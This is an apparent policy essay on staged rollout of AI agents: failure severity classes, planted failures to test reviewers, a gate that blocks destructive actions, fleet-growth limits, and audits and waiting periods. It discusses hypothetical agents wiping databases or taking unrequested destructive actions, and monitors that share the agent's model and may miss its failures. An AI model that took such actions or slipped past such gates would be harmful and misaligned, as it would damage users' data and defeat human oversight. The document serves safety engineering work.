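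Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) gives experimental evidence that even professionals tend to follow an agent. Fifty analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one of the reasonable options. They chose that option 86% of the time. Because the options were matters of judgement, the trial doesn't show how often analysts would miss an outright error. But an analyst who accepts an agent's choice that readily is unlikely to report it as a failure.

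Some companies appear to have become more careful. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% of surveyed organisations that use autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems on the basis of automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August the share was 56%. This suggests that human checking doesn't always decline, though one month's change in a survey doesn't establish a trend.

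A developer can measure what share of failures reviewers catch by planting some. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted failures, they are probably catching between 30% and 50% of similar real ones. Dividing the recorded failure rate by 0.4 then gives an estimate of the true failure rate. The planted failures have to be as hard to notice as real ones. If the reviewer is another copy of the agent's model, it may miss the failures the agent is most likely to make.

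Steady detection matters more than complete detection for judging growth. If reviewers always caught 40% of failures, the recorded failure rate would be too low, but β would still be right. A developer can keep detection steady by having trained reviewers check a random sample of tasks with the same care every month, regardless of what users report.

### One average for unequal harm

Growth models treat all failures alike. Pan and colleagues note that often most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. They estimate risk as the chance of a failure multiplied by the average harm per failure.

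Suppose an agent fails 1,001 times per million tasks. A thousand of the failures cost $10 each and one costs $1 million, so the average cost is $1.01 per task. An update then halves the number of minor failures and doubles the number of severe ones. The failure rate falls by about half, which looks like reliability growth, but the average cost rises to about $2 per task.

Measuring the average cost directly does not help much in a small pilot. Before the update, this agent has a 90% chance of causing no severe failure in 100,000 tasks. If it causes none, the pilot's average cost would be about one cent per task, roughly a hundredth of the true average.

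Counting each severity class separately solves this for minor failures, but there may be too few severe failures to fit a curve. In that case, developers can only estimate an upper limit on the rate of severe failures from how long the agent has run without one.

### What records and mathematics can repair

Better records can solve the problems of falling detection and unequal harm. Developers can measure detection with planted failures and random audits, and can count failures separately for each severity class. These methods need no new theory, but developers must be willing to pay for them. If each log entry includes the agent's version, its permissions and the kind of task, developers can also see which tasks an update broke and how the mix of tasks is changing.

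Conservative mathematics is more useful when the developer knows what has changed but not how much it matters. The developer can use it to give partial credit for an older version's record, adjust for a new mix of familiar tasks, and allow for bursts and shared failures. In each case, the uncertainty means the developer needs more failure-free use or has to make a weaker claim. The developer also has to justify an input that can't be derived from the mathematics, such as φ, the division into classes or the size of a burst.

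Neither approach can predict how an agent will cope with an attacker who invents a new method or with a kind of task that nobody has tested. Neither can predict how a new model will perform if earlier updates give no good reason to expect an improvement. Running the old agent longer on its old tasks does not reduce these uncertainties. The developer can test the new conditions directly, limit the damage a failure could do, or start a new record.

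## What would a rollout rule for AI agents look like?

A developer could combine these methods into one rule for deciding when to release an agent to more users. The rule below is an illustration that no company or regulator has published, and a developer who used it would have to justify its round numbers.

### Four classes of failure

Before the rollout, the developer writes down which failures count, how harmful each kind is and what happens when one occurs. Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to more severe failures, ranging from extra logging for the mildest to isolating the system for the most severe, with pausing the task or asking a person to confirm it in between.

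| Class | Example | Condition for the next stage | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The agent deletes a draft that the user can easily restore | None, but the developer tracks the rate | Fix it in an ordinary update |
| Moderate | One user permanently loses files | Fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, with 95% confidence | Delay growth until the record meets the limit again |
| Serious | The agent wipes a company's database | None so far, and at most a 5% chance of one during the next fix delay | Stop growth and switch off the permission involved |
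| Intolerable | The agent shuts down equipment that keeps patients alive | The agent has no permission that could cause it | Withdraw the agent |

Growth also stops if a fix takes longer than planned, or if reviewers start missing more of the failures the developer plants to test them.

The limit on moderate failures sets a minimum exposure for the first stage. By the rule of three, the developer needs 30,000 tasks without a moderate failure, or about 47,000 if one occurs. Some current agents might not pass. GPT-6 Astra drew severity-3 flags on roughly one in 1,600 simulated coding tasks. At that rate, a first stage of 42,000 tasks would produce about 26 flags. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's severity 3 covers more than permanent loss.

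Serious failures should be too rare to count, so the developer counts a precursor, much as the ETOPS rule uses shutdowns of a single engine. Here the precursor is an attempt at a destructive action that the task didn't call for. A separate program that the agent can't disable, called the gate, stops and records these attempts. Suppose the gate stops eight in 1.5 million tasks. The developer can then be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than one attempt per 100,000 tasks. If the gate also stops all of the 30,000 attempts that the developer plants to test it, it probably misses fewer than one in 10,000. Together, these limits imply less than one serious failure per billion tasks. Showing that directly would take 3 billion tasks without a serious failure.

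As with the failures planted to test reviewers, the planted attempts have to be as hard to stop as real ones, and the gate shouldn't run on the agent's own model.

### The growth limit

If a fault appears today, the fleet may go on running with it until the fix arrives. The developer should therefore be confident about at least that much further use, which means that the confidence horizon has to be longer than the fix delay, Δ. For a fleet that grows exponentially at a rate g, the horizon is ln(k+1)/g, where k is the further use that a clean record supports, as a multiple of past use. A fleet that doubles in a time D has a g of ln 2/D, so the condition is

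D × ln(k+1)/ln 2 > Δ

D > Δ × ln 2/ln(k+1)

This table gives the shortest doubling time that meets the condition at 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence | k | Shortest doubling time, six-week fix delay | Shortest doubling time, one-week fix delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 10 | 1.7 weeks | 2.0 days |
| 0.92 | 5 | 2.3 weeks | 2.7 days |
| 0.90 | 3 | 3 weeks | 3.5 days |
| 0.82 | 1 | 6 weeks | 7 days |
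| 0.50 | 0.2 | 23 weeks | 27 days |

Meta's Muse reached 10 million accounts in a month and a half. If it started from 1,000, it doubled about every 3.4 days. With k at 5, that growth rate would be acceptable only if Meta could find and fix a serious fault in less than nine days.

A fleet growing at the limit becomes k+1 times as large during one fix delay (six times if k is 5), so growth has to stop at the first serious failure rather than when the fix is ready.

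### From 1,000 users to a million

Most developers expand in steps. The largest fleet allowed at each step is the one that would take exactly one fix delay to use up the horizon:

tasks per day = k × tasks completed so far / Δ

Suppose each user gives the agent one task a day, the fix delay is six weeks (42 days), and the developer's prior confidence is 0.92, so k is 5. After six clean weeks with 1,000 users, the agent has completed 42,000 tasks, so the next fleet can have 5 × 42,000/42 = 5,000 users. The last column shows the rule-of-three limit on serious failures if none have occurred by the end of the stage.

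| Weeks | Users | Tasks in the stage | Tasks so far | Limit on serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 7–12 | 5,000 | 210,000 | 252,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
| 13–18 | 30,000 | 1.26 million | 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 19–24 | 180,000 | 7.6 million | 9.1 million | 1 in 3 million |
| From 25 | 1 million | 42 million every six weeks | | |

The agent reaches a million users after 24 weeks. With k at 1, it would take 66.

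The clean record isn't enough to justify the last step. At one failure in 3 million tasks, a million users would together see a serious failure every three days. For a 95% chance of six weeks without one, the agent has to fail less than once in about 800 million tasks. The evidence for a rate that low has to come from the gate and from analysis before release.

The developer needs a separate reliability record for each new permission. If 2% of tasks involve a payment, the first stage includes only 840 payments, and the total doesn't reach 30,000 until week 18. Until then, users approve every payment, and the developer counts each wrong payment that the agent proposes, even if the user rejects it. The developer could then remove the approval step for one stage while keeping the number of users the same. If failures increased, the new permission would be the likely cause. The extra stage would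 delay the full rollout to week 30.

### One serious failure

Suppose the agent wipes a company's database at the end of week 15, when it has 30,000 users and has completed 882,000 tasks. If the estimate of one failure per billion tasks had been right, the chance of a failure this early would have been less than one in 1,000, so the developer should conclude that the analysis missed something rather than attribute the failure to bad luck.

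If the fault causes a failure about once in 882,000 tasks, it will cause an average of 1.4 more failures during the six weeks before the fix, or 48 with a million users. Switching off the permission within a day would reduce that average to 0.03 in the smaller fleet and about one in the larger.

The fix is ready in week 21. The developer now has to decide how much to trust the repaired agent and how much of the old record to count. A strict developer counts none of it and starts again with 1,000 users, while the others keep the agent without the dangerous permission. A more lenient one counts a third of the old tasks. This table shows when the full permission reaches a million users:

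| | Prior confidence of 0.92 after the fix | Prior confidence of 0.82 after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Count none of the old record | Week 45 | Week 87 |
| Count a third of it | Week 33 | Week 69 |

Lower confidence in the repaired agent adds at least 36 weeks, while discarding the old record adds 12 to 18. So the developer should put more effort into finding out why its analysis missed the fault than into arguing about how many old tasks to count.

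The one-third credit comes from the earlier example of an updated agent, in which 755,000 failure-free tasks by the old version replaced about 245,000 by the new one. The old version in that example had no failures, so the credit is generous here.

### After a model change

A one-third credit is a reasonable starting point for a small fix to an agent with a clean record. A new model should get no credit by default, because new models often fail tasks that their predecessors handled. It starts with 1,000 users while everyone else stays on the old model, and takes 24 weeks to reach a million. A developer that changes models every six months would have each one in full use for only about two weeks.

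That would be hard to accept if the new model were safer. A developer whose earlier model changes turned out well could claim more credit by using methods that Salako and Muhammad cite for systems that have probably improved.

### Harms too severe to allow once

For an intolerable failure, a developer might accept no more than a one-in-1,000 chance during the next stage. With k at 5, the developer would have to be about 99.8% sure before release that the agent had no fault that could cause such a failure. The clean record hardly helps, since without it the figure would be 99.9%. Littlewood and Strigini's track-record rule implies that reaching 99.8% would take about 580 earlier products, all free of such faults.

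The rule can't settle this question, so the case for deployment has to rest on limited permissions and analysis before release. Pan and colleagues recommend testing agents in isolated sandboxes, with network access blocked by default, lists of permitted targets and a way to shut the agent down. They want irreversible actions to stay restricted until the controls have worked in the field.

Analysis can be wrong too. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments failed badly. Removing a permission is safer than relying on an analysis of how the agent will use it, although someone still has to check that the agent can't get the same access another way.

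### What the developer has to record

Pan and colleagues advise engineers to write a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy. It states what the system is for, the conditions it may work in, what counts as a failure, the evidence so far and what would make that evidence out of date. They also want each failure linked to the details of the system at the time. The rollout rule depends on these records:

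| Record | Use in the rule |
|---|---|
| Exposure, in tasks, task-hours or tool calls | Calculating failure rates and the horizon |
| Version of the model, instructions and other software | Deciding how much old evidence still counts |
| Tools used and permissions checked | Keeping a separate record for each permission |
| Severity, including attempts that a gate stopped | Applying the right limit and counting precursors |
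| Corrective action, and when it reached every copy | Measuring the fix delay and checking that the fix worked |

The developer also needs to record when each failure happened and when someone noticed it. Otherwise a fault that stayed hidden for two months could appear to have been fixed in a day.

Pan and colleagues accept that companies may protect sensitive content in these logs, as long as enough remains to reconstruct what happened. They report that no public field dataset yet combines failures with exposure and these other details, so outsiders can't estimate the rule's inputs.

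### Waiting periods and auditors

Anthropic is trying a simpler gate. It will wait 14 days before using a new model for research aimed at improving future models, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

The main purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models without human involvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months.

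A fixed wait doesn't require a minimum number of tasks, which weakens it as a reliability test. If staff ran 10,000 tasks a day, two weeks without a serious failure would put an upper limit of one in 47,000 on the rate of serious failures. At 100 tasks a day, the limit would be one in 470. Two weeks may also be too short for anyone to notice a failure, since Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip.

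Anthropic has also made releases depend on a result instead of a date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are filters for harmful use. This resembles an exit criterion, though Amodei's statement doesn't include a numerical standard.

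External audits could make such standards easier to trust. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, including ones to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Blocked attempts at such access would be a useful precursor to count.

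*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The published deadlines also don't include a failure rate that would stop a rollout. To check the rule's limit on moderate failures independently, an auditor would have to review about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no moderate failures. That is a lot of work for people, and an automated reviewer would itself need to be tested with planted failures.

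### What the delay costs users

Waiting has a downside, as RAND argued for self-driving cars. Under the 24-week plan, the agent would do about 159 million fewer tasks than if a million users got it immediately. In return, the plan would prevent about 46 serious failures if the agent had the dangerous fault in the example. At a prior confidence of 0.92 that the agent has no such fault, the chance that it has one is 8%, so the expected number of failures prevented is about 3.7.

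If each task is worth $1 to a user, the delay pays for itself only if a serious failure costs more than about $43 million. Few database wipes would cost that much, so the objection is a good reason not to hold back the whole agent.

The developer can reduce the delay by staging only the dangerous permission. If 2% of tasks need that permission, everyone can use the agent for the other 98% straight away. The plan then delays about 3 million tasks and is worthwhile if a serious failure costs more than about $860,000. This comparison adds up everyone's gains and losses, although the person who loses a database may not have gained from the faster rollout.

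### Rivals that don't wait

A company that follows the rule may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 24-week rollout could use up a lead of that size.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that competition can drive standards down, but argues that companies also copy a rival's responsible practices because these attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to stay ahead. Lifland thinks a slowdown in the United States alone can't make the risks of advanced AI very small, because the country's lead over China is too short.

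Those arguments are mostly about how fast companies develop more capable models. A rollout rule would restrict companies less, since they could follow it and still develop their next models at full speed. It would also give them a safer way to compete, by shortening the fix delay. With a delay of one week instead of six, the agent in the example could reach a million users in about seven weeks. Most of that time would be the 30 days that 1,000 users need to complete the first 30,000 tasks.

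Fixing faults faster won't help a developer much against a rival that ignores the rule entirely. To stop rivals from ignoring it, regulators, insurers or large customers would have to require all developers to comply.

### Defining failures away

A company under pressure to grow could reclassify a serious failure as moderate, or decide that a user who granted full access had authorised a deletion. One safeguard is to keep the original definition of a serious failure for as long as the record continues. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) applies this principle to aircraft that taxi using machine-learned perception. A safety barrier disengages the perception system if the aircraft strays too far from its intended position. If operators later increase the distance allowed, the safety metric still uses the original limit to count failures.

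If a definition must change, the developer can recount the old logs under the new definition and publish both counts. An auditor can apply the original definition to a random sample of logs.

Counting blocked attempts also creates an incentive to weaken the gate, because a less sensitive gate blocks fewer actions and makes the agent look safer. Planted attempts help reveal this, since a weakened gate would miss more of them.

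Prior confidence is harder to protect from this kind of pressure, because nobody can measure it directly and raising it from 0.90 to 0.92 shortens the rollout from 36 weeks to 24. An auditor or regulator with no stake in the launch date could set it instead, using the record of the company's earlier releases.
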